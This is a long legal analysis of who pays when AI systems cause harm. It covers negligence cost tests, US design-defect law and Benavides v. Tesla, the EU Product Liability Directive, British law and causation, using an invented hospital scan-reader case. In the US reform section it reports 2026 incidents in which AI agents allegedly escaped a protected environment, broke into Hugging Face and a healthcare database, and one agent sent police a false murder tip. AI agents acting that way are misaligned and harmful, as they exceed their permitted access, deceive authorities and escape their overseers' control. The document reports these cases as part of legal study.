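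The test also ignores who gains and who is harmed. The hospital saves $60,000 by skipping the check, while the patient bears the injury. If L depends on lost earnings, an injury to a retired person counts for less than the same injury to a banker, and a hospital with poorer patients would appear to need fewer precautions. Many people would also reject the idea that a company may knowingly accept a death because preventing it would cost slightly more than the damages.

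As *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) explains, Diamantis would call an AI system reasonable if it causes less harm than the weighted average of all the people and AI systems doing the same task. This test requires neither the formula nor an examination of the model's inner workings. Again with invented figures, suppose that human readers handle 60% of head scans and miss 8 bleeds in 100, while AI systems handle 40% and miss 4. The weighted average is 6.4, so a tool that misses 5 would pass, and one that misses 7 would fail even though it is better than the human readers. If AI systems came to handle 90% of scans with the same error rates, the average would fall to 4.4, and the tool that misses 5 would fail without getting any worse. No court has to adopt this test, and it would do little to help a patient injured by a tool that is better than average but badly monitored at one hospital.

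Even a perfectly applied cost test leaves some victims without compensation. In the original example, the yearly check prevents one of the two expected missed cases. If no other precaution was worth its cost, the hospital was not careless towards the second patient, who has no claim for breach of the ordinary duty of care. The taskforce, quoted by Freshfields, describes this result as "the risk of harm lies where it falls". Hawthorne's doubts about using negligence for software agents stem from the same gap.

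## Proving a defective product under US law

A patient who cannot show that the hospital was careless may still have a claim against the software's supplier if the software was defective. Product liability in the United States is mostly state law, so the rules vary. If the man with the missed brain bleed had gone to an American hospital, he would first have to prove that the scan reader is a product and that it was defective when the developer supplied it, and then that the defect caused his injury.

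### Whether software counts as a product

Product liability developed around physical goods. The Third Restatement defines a product as tangible personal property that a business distributes for use or consumption. It extends the term to things such as electricity when people buy and use them in a similar way. Software fits this definition awkwardly because a hospital may receive only access over the internet.

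Courts have also hesitated to impose strict liability for ideas. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two mushroom hunters relied on an encyclopedia, ate a poisonous species and needed liver transplants. The Ninth Circuit refused to treat the book's contents as a product, partly because strict liability might discourage authors from publishing. It distinguished aeronautical charts, which other courts had treated as products because pilots use them as technical tools. The court suggested that software might also count as a product if it fails to produce the result it was designed for.

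*Rodgers v. Christie* (2020) is less helpful to claimants. New Jersey judges used a risk-scoring tool to help decide whom to release before trial, and a released man allegedly murdered Christian Rodgers, whose mother sued the foundation behind the tool. The Third Circuit held that the tool was not a product, because it was not distributed commercially and it offered information and guidance rather than anything like tangible property. The developer of a scan reader would cite this case. The patient would answer that the developer sells its tool, and that nobody weighs up a score of 0.31 as they would an idea in a book, because the software itself acts on the score by leaving the scan in the queue.

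The main recent ruling is *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. Megan Garcia sued over the death of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, who killed himself after talking to a chatbot modelled on a *Game of Thrones* character. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida allowed claims about the app's design, including its failure to check users' ages, but rejected claims about the chatbot's words. The judge also allowed a claim against Google as the supplier of a component, which should worry developers of general-purpose models. According to Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety* (2026), the ruling extends to AI an approach from social media addiction litigation, where courts look at how a feature functions instead of whether all software is a product.

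This distinction helps the patient whose bleed was missed, because the complaint is about an alert threshold and a queue. It makes a claim harder for someone who followed a chatbot's bad medical or investment advice, because the harm came from the chatbot's words. That claimant would have to identify a missing feature, such as a block on dosage questions.

*Garcia* will probably never produce an appeal ruling. The court dismissed the case in January 2026 after the parties agreed to settle, and gave them 90 days to finalise the deal or reopen the case (JURIST, *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide*, 2026). Character.AI has since filed for bankruptcy, according to *Strict liability is gaining traction as an idea for forcing AI companies* (Kahn, 2026). That leaves one trial judge's decision, which assumed that Garcia's allegations were true and does not bind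 other courts.

### Defects in manufacture, design and warnings

A product has a manufacturing defect if it departs from its intended design, however careful the maker was. The usual example is a cracked bottle in a batch of sound ones. Machine learning models rarely fail in this way, because every hospital receives the same file, which gives the same scan the same score every time. A manufacturing defect claim would fit if the hospital had received a corrupted file, the wrong version, or a model that somebody had tampered with before delivery.

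Mislabelled training scans are a harder case. The patient could argue that the developer intended the labels to be right, so the model departs from its design. The developer would reply that the design is the finished model it tested and released, including its flaws. The developer's argument seems stronger, because every copy has the flaw.

Most claims will therefore be about design, meaning the choices common to every copy. For the scan reader, these include the training data, the alert threshold, the types of scanner it accepts, and what happens to a scan with a low score.

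A product can also be defective because of inadequate warnings, for example if the developer did not mention the untested scanner. In many states the duty to warn continues after the sale if the developer learns of a serious risk and can reach its customers, which is easy when they all subscribe to the software. This claim may be the least expensive to prove because the patient doesn't have to show that a better model was possible. But the patient must show that the hospital would have acted on the warning. A notice that the software "may make mistakes" is little use to a radiologist who needs to know which scans to distrust. Under the Restatement, a warning also does not excuse a design that the developer could reasonably have made safer.

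### How courts judge a design

Courts use two main tests for a design defect, and Florida uses both. The *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026), filed in support of Tesla, sets out the Florida versions.

Under the consumer-expectations test, a product is defective if it fails to perform as safely as an ordinary consumer would expect when using it as intended or in a foreseeable way. This works for a car whose brakes fail, but it is harder to apply to a scan-reading tool, because few people know how many bleeds it should catch and the patient may not know that the hospital uses one. In California, *Soule v. General Motors* (1994) limits the test to cases where people know from everyday experience how safe the product should be. Advertising could help the claimant, since a developer that promotes its tool as safe on any scanner creates that expectation.

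Under the risk-utility test, the claimant must show that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the foreseeable risks, and that omitting it made the product not reasonably safe. The court weighs the added safety against cost, lost usefulness and any new dangers. This resembles the cost-benefit test for negligence, and many lawyers doubt that such a design claim is really strict liability. However, the claimant does not have to prove what the developer's staff knew or how they behaved.

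The Restatement normally requires the claimant to show an alternative design, but makes an exception for manifestly unreasonable designs, such as a toy gun that fires hard pellets fast enough to injure children. States differ on whether to follow the Restatement. The Florida Supreme Court declined to require an alternative design in *Aubin v. Union Carbide* (2015). In California, under *Barker v. Lull Engineering* (1978), once the claimant shows that the design caused the injury, the manufacturer must prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks. This burden of proof could decide a case about a machine learning model, because the developer holds the training data and test results.

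Florida's statute requires courts to judge a product by the state of the art when the company made it, so a 2026 model is not a fair alternative to one sold in 2023. However, if a developer updates its subscription software every month, the patient could argue that it is supplying a new product each time.

### When an error is a defect

A miss alone does not prove a defect, so the patient must identify a choice the developer could reasonably have made differently and show that the change would have made the tool safer overall. The patient does not need to build a prototype if a qualified expert can explain why the alternative was feasible. But for a machine learning model, an expert's claim that more training data would have fixed the problem may not be convincing unless the expert has trained a model and tested it.

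A developer may replace its model with a new version that is better on average but worse for some patients. In this invented example, the developer runs the old and new versions on the same 1,000 scans, all of which show a bleed.

| | Old version catches it | Old version misses it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| New version catches it | 920 | 30 | 950 |
| New version misses it | 20 | 30 | 50 |
| Total | 940 | 60 | 1,000 |

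Suppose our patient is one of the 20 whose bleeds only the old version would have caught. The old version would have saved him, but it misses 60 bleeds, while the new one misses 50. Under the Restatement, an alternative design that would have prevented his injury is not enough if it introduces equal or greater dangers. He has a better argument if he proposes running both versions and alerting staff when either finds a bleed, which would miss only 30. The developer would then have to show that the extra false alarms outweigh the 20 additional bleeds caught.

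A competitor's better tool is good evidence that a safer design was feasible, but the comparison has to be fair. A tool that misses 40 bleeds in 1,000 instead of 50, but raises alarms on 25% of healthy scans instead of 10%, may simply use a lower alarm threshold. The expert should test both tools on the same scans and at the same false-alarm rate. The developer may also object that it had no access to the competitor's training data, and the patient would have to show that the developer could have obtained similar data at a reasonable cost.

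The patient's best alternative is a narrower permitted use, in which the software would refuse scans from any scanner on which the developer had not tested it. He would not have to prove that anyone could have trained a more accurate model. Medical image files normally record the scanner's make and model, so this check would cost little to build. Until somebody had tested the tool on the new scanner, the hospital would go back to reading every scan within the hour.

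The tool could include a human check by sending every unread head scan to a radiologist after an hour, whatever its score. Urgent cases would still come first, so the tool would keep most of its value. The developer would say that staffing is the hospital's responsibility, which is a fair point if the hospital switched off the time limit but a weak one if the software never offered it. Human checks are less promising in trading or missile defence, where there may be no time for them. Where there is time, the claimant still needs evidence that the person checking would have noticed the error instead of accepting the system's output.

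Occasionally a claimant can succeed without proving a specific defect. The Restatement allows a court to infer a defect from an accident of a kind that ordinarily results from one. This would cover scan-reading software that gave every scan the same score, but not software that missed a small bleed. In most states, a patient whose bleed was missed loses if no reasonable alternative design would have caught it, just as he would in negligence.

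### A jury verdict on driver assistance

A Florida jury considered similar alternatives in *Benavides v. Tesla*. On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S through Key Largo using Autopilot, a driver-assistance system that keeps a car in its lane and adjusts its speed. McGee dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. The car went through a stop sign at about 62 miles per hour and hit a parked Chevrolet, killing Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, and seriously injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

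The claimants argued that the car should have had geofencing to stop McGee from using Autopilot on that road, a camera to check that he was watching the road, and automatic braking that responded to hazards outside the lane. They also said that Tesla's warnings were inadequate. The judge had rejected their manufacturing defect claim before trial, so the case was about design and warnings. Tesla's marketing was part of the evidence. Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects Following 70-Page Summary Judgment* describes a 2016 video in which Tesla used staged footage and told viewers that the person in the driver's seat was there only for legal reasons.

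On 1 August 2025 the jury found McGee 67% at fault and Tesla 33%. It valued the claimants' losses at $129 million, which made Tesla's share about $43 million. It also awarded $200 million in punitive damages against Tesla alone, bringing Tesla's total to about $243 million. According to the defence law firm WSHB, this was the first US verdict to hold Tesla liable for a death tied directly to Autopilot's operation.

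In February 2026, Judge Beth Bloom refused to overturn the verdict, finding that the evidence "more than supports" it (Insurance Journal, 2026). Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce listed the appeal as pending in August 2026.

In its brief, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce argues that the missing features were not industry custom in 2019, that ordinary buyers did not expect them, and that braking for objects outside the lane could cause collisions when the car reacted to hazards that weren't there. The braking point is a proper risk-utility argument. The custom point is less persuasive, because the test concerns what was feasible, and General Motors had been selling a system with both geofencing and a driver-facing camera since 2017. The Chamber is more persuasive in pointing out that McGee was pressing the accelerator and so overriding part of the system,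 which makes it fair to ask whether the extra features would have prevented the crash.

The punitive award may be easier to challenge. The attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia want the court to cancel the judgment or at least limit punitive damages to three times the compensatory sum, according to an Electrek report carried by the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (2026). The limit would reduce punitive damages to about $128 million, based on Tesla's $43 million share of that sum. Electrek also reports that a Florida bill to limit the liability of companies that make such systems died in committee in March 2026, though its sponsor can refile it.

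### How far the verdict helps in other sectors

A jury gives no reasons and its verdict sets no precedent, so *Benavides* is mainly useful as a model for building a claim. The plaintiffs were bystanders who had not bought the car. The driver's carelessness reduced Tesla's share of the damages but did not defeat the claim.

A patient could argue that the scanner check is the medical equivalent of geofencing, and could compare the developer's advertising with the limits in its manual. If the radiologist was also careless, the developer might still have to pay part of the damages. Federal preemption may block such claims for some medical devices.

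A claimant could argue that a military target recogniser trained on desert images should have been designed not to label objects in snow. Risk-utility would be the natural test, because the consumer-expectations test makes little sense for a weapon used by trained soldiers. However, the government contractor defence may protect a company that built what the government specified.

A finding that a product is defective helps plaintiffs least in finance. If a trading model only lost money, the economic loss rule usually bars the client's product liability claim, even if the client can show that a better alternative design existed.

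### Proposals to change the law

The AI LEAD Act (U.S. Senate, *S. 2937*, 2025), which Senators Durbin and Hawley introduced in September 2025, would remove several of these obstacles. It would classify AI systems as products and let injured people sue in federal court for careless design, inadequate warnings, breach of express warranty, or a defective and unreasonably dangerous condition. In a design claim, the claimant would normally have to show that a reasonable alternative design existed. Breaking an applicable safety rule would establish a defect, but compliance would only be evidence against a defect. Developers could not unreasonably limit their liability by contract. The bill would cover injuries that occurred before it became law if the claimant sued afterwards.

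The effect on finance could be large because "harm" would include financial injury, as the defence lawyer Bexis (2025) points out. Bexis calls the bill biased because breaking a rule would count for more than following one. Hawley, quoted by the Senate Judiciary Committee, argues that parents should be able to sue an AI company just as they can sue the maker of a defective toy car. The bill provides for strict liability even if the developer took all possible care, but it never defines a "defective condition", so it would not settle when an error is a defect. It had received no votes by August 2026, according to PolicyRisk.

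The RISE Act, which Senator Cynthia Lummis introduced in June 2025, would protect developers of AI tools from civil liability for errors when professionals such as doctors or financial advisers use the tools to serve clients. To qualify, a developer would first have to publish a model card, which describes the model and its performance, and a specification of how the model should behave (LegisTrack, *RISE Act of 2025*). In *Lummis Introduces AI Legislation to Foster Development & Strengthen Professional Responsibility* (2025), the senator's office presents the bill as a way to keep professionals responsible for checking outputs, and denies that it creates blanket immunity.

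That reasoning works best when the professional can check the output, but a radiologist can't check the score of a scan still waiting in the queue. If the safe harbour covered the queueing tool, the patient whose bleed was missed might be able to sue only the hospital and its staff. The bill was still in the Senate Commerce Committee in June 2026, according to PolicySoup's *RISE Act of 2025*.

The American Law Institute's AI project was at the discussion-draft stage in June 2026. It could influence judges without a vote in Congress, as the Restatement has.

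The debate changed after July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Platkin LLP's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* alleges that hundreds of agents had escaped a protected environment, that OpenAI did not find out until days later, and that agents gained access to an Australian government healthcare database. The lawsuit seeks to halt frontier AI development rather than win damages. Kahn reports that in October Anthropic disclosed that one of its internal agents had sent Philadelphia police a false tip about a murder.

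Product liability fits these incidents poorly because the companies were running the agents themselves rather than selling them, and because a hacked organisation mostly loses time and money. Eastland (2026) reports in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* that the Trump administration nevertheless prefers existing liability law to new safety rules, while legal experts doubt that the law is strong enough.

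Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026) reports that the law professor Paul Ohm urged Congress at a Senate hearing on 30 September to make AI developers strictly liable. Strict liability can go further here than in product law, where the injured person must still prove a defect. Kahn compares it to the rule for tigers, whose owners must pay for injuries even if they took precautions. Under such a rule, a patient harmed by a tool that reads scans would not have to find an alternative design, but developers would also have to pay for bleeds that no tool or radiologist could have caught. Kahn warns that strict liability might not work, could restrict open-source development, and might push AI companies into their customers' businesses. That last effect is plausible because a developer that must pay for every misuse has a reason to keep control of its model.

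The bills that followed are more cautious. Hawley's proposal would make developers liable for reckless design and users liable for reckless deployment, and recklessness is harder to prove than negligence. Hawley introduced it with Senator Chris Murphy, as *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say* (Graham, 2026) reported on 1 October. Representative Lori Trahan's CLAIM Act would make it easier for outsiders to sue developers over harm caused by their agents, according to *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026). Trahan released it on 7 October only as a discussion draft.

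Two other bills don't mention compensation but could still help claimants. The Stop Rogue AI Act would direct NIST to publish standards for securing AI agents (Axios, *New bill cracks down on AI agents after Hugging Face breach*, 2026). The second bill would require developers to be able to shut a model down immediately (Nextgov/FCW, *Lawmakers introduce bill mandating kill switches for AI models*, 2026). If either became law, a claimant could point to the official standard or the required switch as a reasonable alternative design.

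## Strict liability for software in the EU and the UK

American courts still disagree about whether software is a product, but *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) defines it as one in EU law. A manufacturer must therefore pay for injuries caused by a defect in its software, even if it took every possible care. The directive replaces one from 1985 and covers products released on the EU market after 8 December 2026. The new directive's original text set the start one day later, which left products released on 9 December covered by neither directive until a correction in May 2026 fixed the error.

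Whether the old or new law applies depends on when the product was released, not when the injury occurred. If a tool released in 2025 misses a brain bleed in 2028, the old law applies, and it is unclear whether that law covers software. But few tools stay the same for three years, and a substantial modification creates a new product. The directive's recitals (explanatory paragraphs before the articles) apply this rule to software updates and to changes that an AI system makes by continuous learning. A 2025 tool that receives a new model in 2027 could therefore come under the new rules, while a small bug fix would leave it under the old ones.

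### What counts as a product and who made it

Software is a product whether it is installed on a device, downloaded or accessed through a cloud subscription, so the patient's claim no longer depends on whether the hospital bought the scan reader as part of the CT machine. The directive still does not cover services as such, but it treats a digital service that a product needs in order to work, such as live traffic data for a navigation system, as a component.

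EU product liability law does not treat information as a product. In *VI v KRONE-Verlag* (2021), decided under the old directive, an Austrian newspaper had mistakenly told readers to leave grated horseradish on the skin for hours instead of minutes. A reader who did so had a toxic reaction, but the EU's Court of Justice held that the newspaper was not a defective product. A developer whose chatbot gave bad medical advice would cite this case. The user could reply that the new directive's recitals exclude the contents of files such as e-books, whereas a chatbot generates each answer as it runs. No court has decided which argument is right.

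The directive also excludes free and open-source software that nobody supplies commercially. It does apply if the supplier charges a price or, in most cases, takes users' personal data in exchange. A company that builds a volunteer's free model into a commercial scan reader is liable for the model's defects, though the volunteer is not.

The manufacturer is whoever develops the product, sells it under their own name or develops it for their own use. A hospital that writes its own scan reader can therefore be a manufacturer, and the recitals extend the directive to products made for publicly funded services. A hospital that buys a tool can also become a manufacturer by substantially modifying it without the developer's consent. Unless product safety law sets a different threshold, a modification is substantial if it changes the tool's performance, purpose or type in a way the developer's risk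 assessment did not foresee, and so creates or increases a hazard. Retraining a scan reader on children's scans could qualify.

A model developer can be liable as the manufacturer of a component if its model was defective and made the finished tool defective. The developer avoids liability if it proves that the defect came from the tool's design or from the application developer's instructions. Strict liability is a better route for a patient than negligence, under which the UK taskforce doubted that a model developer would usually owe a duty of care.

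If the manufacturer is outside the EU, the patient can also sue the importer or the manufacturer's authorised representative in the EU. If no responsible company in the EU can be found, the patient can ask a distributor to name one or to name its own supplier, and the distributor becomes liable if it does neither within a month. No contract term can reduce what any of them owes the patient.

### When software is defective

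A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public at large is entitled to expect or that the law requires. The claimant does not have to propose a reasonable alternative design, as most American claimants do. Judges consider all the circumstances, and several of those listed in Article 7 suit machine learning systems:

- how the manufacturer presented the product, and how people could foreseeably use it
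- the foreseeable effect of other products used with it, such as a new CT scanner
- its ability to go on learning after release
- safety requirements, including those on cybersecurity
- whether a product meant to prevent damage failed to do so.

The recitals give a smoke alarm as an example of a product meant to prevent damage. Software that alerts staff to bleeding in the brain has a similar purpose, but neither a single missed bleed nor the existence of a better rival product would prove it defective. However, a warning label does not make an otherwise unsafe product safe.

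The European Union's recitals are unusually strict about products that learn. A manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour remains liable when that behaviour causes harm. The developer of a software agent therefore gains little by arguing that nobody could have predicted the agent's exact steps, although that argument carries more weight in a negligence claim.

The recitals also let a court treat a product as defective because it belongs to the same production series as one already proven defective. The idea comes from litigation over pacemakers, but it may matter more for software, since every copy of a version is identical. One patient's successful claim could help everyone harmed by the same version, if the same defect affected them. For example, proof that an imaging tool fails on one make of scanner would not help a patient scanned on another.

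### Updates and the manufacturer's defences

A manufacturer can normally escape liability by proving that the defect probably did not exist when it released the product. But a software developer, unlike the maker of a kettle, keeps control of its product after release for as long as it can supply updates. During that time, it cannot use this defence if the defect came from its software, an update, a connected service or the lack of an update needed for safety.

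The directive does not itself require anyone to issue updates. A developer that supplied a security update is not liable for its absence if the hospital did not install it. The patient could still argue that the unpatched version was already defective when the developer supplied it.

A manufacturer also has a state-of-the-art defence if it proves that nobody could have discovered the defect using the most advanced knowledge accessible anywhere, so its own ignorance is no excuse. Under the recitals, this includes knowledge that becomes accessible at any time while the product is within the manufacturer's control. If researchers publish a new kind of attack in 2028, a developer that still updates its tool in 2029 will struggle to argue that the weakness was undiscoverable. Nor is a defect undiscoverable merely because nobody can explain why a neural network misreads a particular scan, since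 a simple test on the new scanner would have revealed the drop in accuracy.

Member states can exclude this defence. Finland has long excluded it and will continue to, while Germany keeps it except for genetically engineered products, according to Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026).

What the manufacturer owes the injured person can be reduced only by the fault of that person or of someone for whom that person is responsible. Anyone else's conduct does not reduce it. The recitals apply this even to a hacker who exploits a vulnerability, though the claimant must still show that the vulnerability made the product defective. The general law on attackers is less favourable to claimants.

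### Getting the evidence and using the presumptions

Claimants must still prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, but the directive helps them in two ways.

A claimant who has presented enough evidence to make the claim plausible can ask the court to order the developer to disclose relevant evidence. The request must be necessary and proportionate, and judges can protect trade secrets, for example by limiting who reads a document. Under the recitals, defendants should compile new documents where necessary, such as a table of missed bleeds by type of scanner. American claimants already have broad rights to documents, but the rule is a large change for parts of continental Europe.

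The other is a set of presumptions that the developer must rebut. The court presumes a defect if the developer withholds evidence it had to disclose, if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent the kind of harm the claimant suffered, or if an obvious malfunction caused the damage. One missed bleed would not be enough to show an obvious malfunction, as under the similar American rule. Once the claimant has established a defect, the court presumes causation if the damage is of a kind that the defect typically causes.

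In technically difficult cases, a claimant who still faces excessive difficulties of proof after disclosure need only show under Article 10(4) that a defect, or its link to the damage, is "likely". Under the recitals, machine learning may cause such difficulties, and a claimant need not explain how the AI system works to prove that they exist.

How much this helps claimants depends on the country. Many continental courts ordinarily require a high degree of probability, so "likely" lowers the standard of proof considerably. In Ireland, where claimants already need to show a probability of only just over 50%, it may make little difference unless judges read "likely" as something less. The directive does not give a figure.

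National laws may also differ. Finland and Sweden proposed wording less demanding than "excessive difficulties", and Reed Smith questions whether the directive allows that. *EU Member States Begin Rolling Out New Product Liability Rules* (Freeman, Oberschelp de Meneses and colleagues, 2025) contrasts the disclosure rules in Denmark's bill, which lets courts order the creation of new documents, with those in Finland's, which limits orders to existing evidence and rules out fines for refusing.

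### Breaches of safety rules as proof of defect

The presumption for breaking a safety rule links compensation to three EU regulations. A claimant should check each regulation's exclusions and dates before relying on it.

| Law | Medical products | Military products | When it applies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product Liability Directive | Covers medical devices and their software. Countries may keep certain older liability schemes for medicines. | No exclusion | Products released after 8 December 2026 |
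| Medical Device Regulation | Covers devices, including software with a medical purpose | Does not cover weapons | Since May 2021, with later deadlines for some older devices |
| AI Act, high-risk rules | Cover AI in devices that need an outside safety assessment | Exclude systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes | 2 August 2028 for AI in medical devices; 2 December 2027 for uses such as credit scoring |
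| Cyber Resilience Act | Excludes devices under the Medical Device Regulation | Excludes products made only for defence or national security | 11 December 2027, though manufacturers have had to report exploited vulnerabilities since September 2026 |

The Medical Device Regulation is the most useful of the three for the scan reader because it already applies. It requires developers to manage risks, validate their software and protect it against unauthorised access. If the developer never validated the tool on a scanner that its manual listed as suitable, the patient could argue that the developer broke a rule meant to prevent missed diagnoses. If the court agreed, it would presume a defect.

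The AI Act's high-risk rules will add requirements on training data, automatic logs and human oversight. The recitals to the directive mention missing logs as a breach that can trigger the presumption. The rules do not apply to medical devices until August 2028, so a developer that ignores them before then has not broken a mandatory requirement. A claimant can still use them as evidence of what makes a tool safe.

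The rule must also protect against the risk that materialised. A failure to register a system in a public database would not help a patient prove that the system misread scans. A hospital's own breach, such as not assigning trained staff to supervise the system, does not show that the system was defective either, though it may prove that the hospital was negligent.

The Cyber Resilience Act excludes weapons and software that reads medical scans, so of the three sectors it matters mainly for finance. It covers software such as a banking app on a customer's phone, and a developer that left a known security hole in the app would face a presumption that the app was defective. The customer could still recover only for the types of loss that the Product Liability Directive covers.

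### Three invented claims

The directive compensates only natural persons, not companies. It covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property not used exclusively for work, and loss of data not used for work. It does not cover damage to the defective product itself. Pure economic loss, breaches of privacy and discrimination are not grounds for a claim on their own.

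In this version of the case, the man with the missed brain bleed is a patient in Munich, where the hospital subscribed to a scan reader released in February 2027. As before, the tool misses 19 bleeds in 100 on the new scanner and 6 on the old one. He sues the developer and obtains its test results, which show that it never tested the tool on this common type of scanner. This is strong evidence of a defect, because buyers could expect the tool either to work on ordinary equipment or to reject the scan. The 68% chance that the defect caused this miss might not satisfy a German judge under the ordinary standard of proof, but the court should presume causation because an untreated bleed is the kind of harm that such a defect typically causes. The hospital's failure to retest the tool does not reduce what the developer owes him. He can recover the cost of care and lost earnings, and German law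 also allows compensation for pain and suffering.

In a hypothetical case, a drone delivered to the army in March 2027 mistakes a delivery van on a snowy road for a target during an exercise in Lithuania, and the driver loses a leg. He can sue the drone's manufacturer because the directive has no exclusion for weapons. A defect looks plausible if the developer trained the recogniser only on summer images. But the AI Act and the Cyber Resilience Act do not apply, so he cannot use a breach of either to establish a defect, and military secrecy may limit what the manufacturer discloses. The manufacturer would probably argue that it built what the army ordered, but the directive's defence covers defects caused by obeying legal requirements, and an ordinary contract specification doesn't seem to be one. Someone injured by a drone strike outside Europe would be in a much weaker position, because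 another country's law would usually govern the claim.

A woman in Amsterdam loses €40,000 when a faulty update makes her investment app sell at the wrong prices. The app is a product and the update may well be defective, but she recovers nothing under the directive because her loss is purely financial. If the loss led to a recognised psychiatric illness, she could try to claim for therapy and missed work. She still could not claim the €40,000, because that loss caused the illness rather than resulting from it. She would have a better argument if the update had erased the only copy of the key to her private cryptocurrency wallet. The directive covers destroyed personal data and the material losses that follow from it, though no court has decided whether those losses include the value of the coins. For ordinary trading losses, she would have to rely on her contract or on financial regulation.

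### Which countries have changed their law

Member states have until 9 December 2026 to write the directive into national law. Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had done so by August 2026, according to Reed Smith. Germany's parliament passed its act on 8 October, and the official gazette published it on 27 October (Januschewsky, 2026, *Neue Produkthaftung*). Austria will be late, because although its justice ministry had published a draft, the government had still not sent a bill to parliament on 4 December.

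The information on other countries is older. In August, Reed Smith counted eleven other countries with draft laws, including Italy, Poland and the Netherlands. Others, including France and Ireland, had taken only early steps, and Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal and Spain had made no known public progress.

Late implementation of the directive hurts claimants because a person generally cannot enforce a directive against a private company, as the Court of Justice confirmed in *Faccini Dori* (1994). Judges must interpret existing national law to fit the directive as far as the national law's wording allows. This may be enough to bring software within the word "product" but is unlikely to create new presumptions. Someone who loses compensation because a government was late may be able to sue the state under *Francovich* (1991), but this requires a second lawsuit.

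### The withdrawn AI Liability Directive

In 2022 the European Commission also proposed the AI Liability Directive, for claims based on fault, but it withdrew the proposal in 2025 as part of a drive to simplify EU rules. The directive would have helped claimants obtain evidence about high-risk AI systems and, under certain conditions, required courts to presume that the defendant's fault caused the system's output. It would also have covered claims against deployers such as banks, and losses that national law compensates but product liability does not, so it would have been more useful to the Amsterdam investor than the Product Liability Directive.

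Several incidents in 2026, in which AI agents broke into other organisations' systems, revived the argument. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes a debate in the European Parliament on 22 October. Alex Agius Saliba, a Maltese Socialist, called the withdrawal "a big mistake" and asked for the law to be brought back. Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, wants a liability act that also covers testing and development, and said that nobody calls an exploding phone charger innovative. Arba Kokalari, a Swedish member from the centre-right, replied that Europe needs less regulation and already has a full rulebook in the AI Act.

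Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's head of technology policy, has also said that the AI Act is enough. But the division doesn't follow party lines exactly. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute told Jahangir (2026), in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, that the centre-right MEP Axel Voss is among those who see gaps in the law.

The AI Act lets regulators fine companies but gives injured people no right to damages, so Kokalari's argument does not address compensation. The comparison with a phone charger is also imperfect, because a person physically injured by AI software can now sue its manufacturer much as the charger's owner can. There is a stronger case for a new law to cover the losses that product liability excludes. For example, a company hacked during another company's AI test cannot claim under the directive, which compensates only natural persons, so it would have to prove fault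 under national law.

### The Consumer Protection Act 1987

Great Britain still uses the Consumer Protection Act 1987, which implemented the old European directive. The Act's test for a defect is almost the same as the EU's, but it applies to "goods" and electricity and does not mention software.

English judges have treated software as goods only when it is supplied on a physical medium. In *St Albans v ICL* (1996), a dispute over faulty tax software, Sir Iain Glidewell said that a disk carrying a program counts as goods but the program alone does not. His remark concerned the law of sale and was not necessary to the decision, so a court applying the 1987 Act could depart from it. A claimant could argue that the distinction makes no sense now that the same program can be downloaded. That argument is still a risky basis for a strict liability claim against a developer that supplies its scan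 reader only through the cloud.

The Act also lacks the EU's presumptions. In *Gee v DePuy* (2018), more than 300 people with metal hip implants lost because they could not prove that the implants were less safe than the public was entitled to expect, despite a great deal of statistical and medical evidence. A patient challenging a neural network would find it at least as hard to prove a defect. However, English claimants have reasonably broad rights to see the defendant's documents, so the lack of a special disclosure rule matters less.

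The Law Commission's *Product Liability Terms of Reference* (2025) call the Act "no longer fit for purpose", partly because of AI. The Commission's *Product liability* consultation, which opened on 8 October 2026, proposes defining AI systems and other software as products however they are supplied. The proposals would also compensate people for lost data and, where evidence is exceptionally difficult to obtain, create a rebuttable presumption of defect with a way of sharing risk. The existing defences would stay, with changes for digital products.

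These proposals would bring British law close to the EU's. The consultation closes on 14 January 2027, the final report should follow late that year, and Parliament would then have to pass a new law. In Northern Ireland, however, the new directive applies under the Windsor Framework, the post-Brexit agreement on trade, as a committee of the Northern Ireland Assembly explained. A patient in Belfast could therefore have a strict liability claim over cloud software that a patient in London does not have.

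## Proving that the system's failure caused the harm

A claimant who has proved carelessness or a defect must still produce evidence that it caused the harm, unless an EU court presumes causation. The patient with the missed brain bleed must show that the careless act or defect caused the low score, and that the low score caused his permanent weakness.

Courts ordinarily use the but-for test for both connections. They ask whether the harm would probably still have happened without the defendant's wrong, with everything else unchanged. If so, the wrong did not cause it.

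The comparison depends on what the defendant did wrong. If the patient says the developer should have trained its tool on common scanners, he must show that a properly trained tool would have scored his scan above the 0.50 threshold. The comparison is easier if he says the hospital should have retested the tool, because the hospital would have gone back to hourly reading and a radiologist would have seen his bleed whatever score the tool gave. He would not have to prove that the new scanner caused the low score.

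The claimant must also show that an earlier reading would have led to an operation within his neurosurgeon's two-hour limit. If the hospital normally needs 90 minutes to get a patient into surgery, reading the scan after an hour would have been too late, and he loses even though the software clearly failed.

A developer might argue that what the system learned after release, rather than any human decision, caused the wrong output. The UK taskforce compares an autonomous system to a child. As Deka Chambers explains, a child's act, even a deliberate one, does not usually break the chain of causation. The Association of Personal Injury Lawyers had warned that treating learned behaviour as a break in the chain would leave injured people with nobody to sue. The comparison seems fair where the developer chose to let its product keep learning.

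### When a person could have ignored the output

Causation is harder to prove when a person decided how to act on the system's output. For example, the defendant can argue that a radiologist would have made the same mistake without the software, or would have ignored a correct alert. The radiologist's testimony about what she would have done is weak evidence once a lawsuit has begun.

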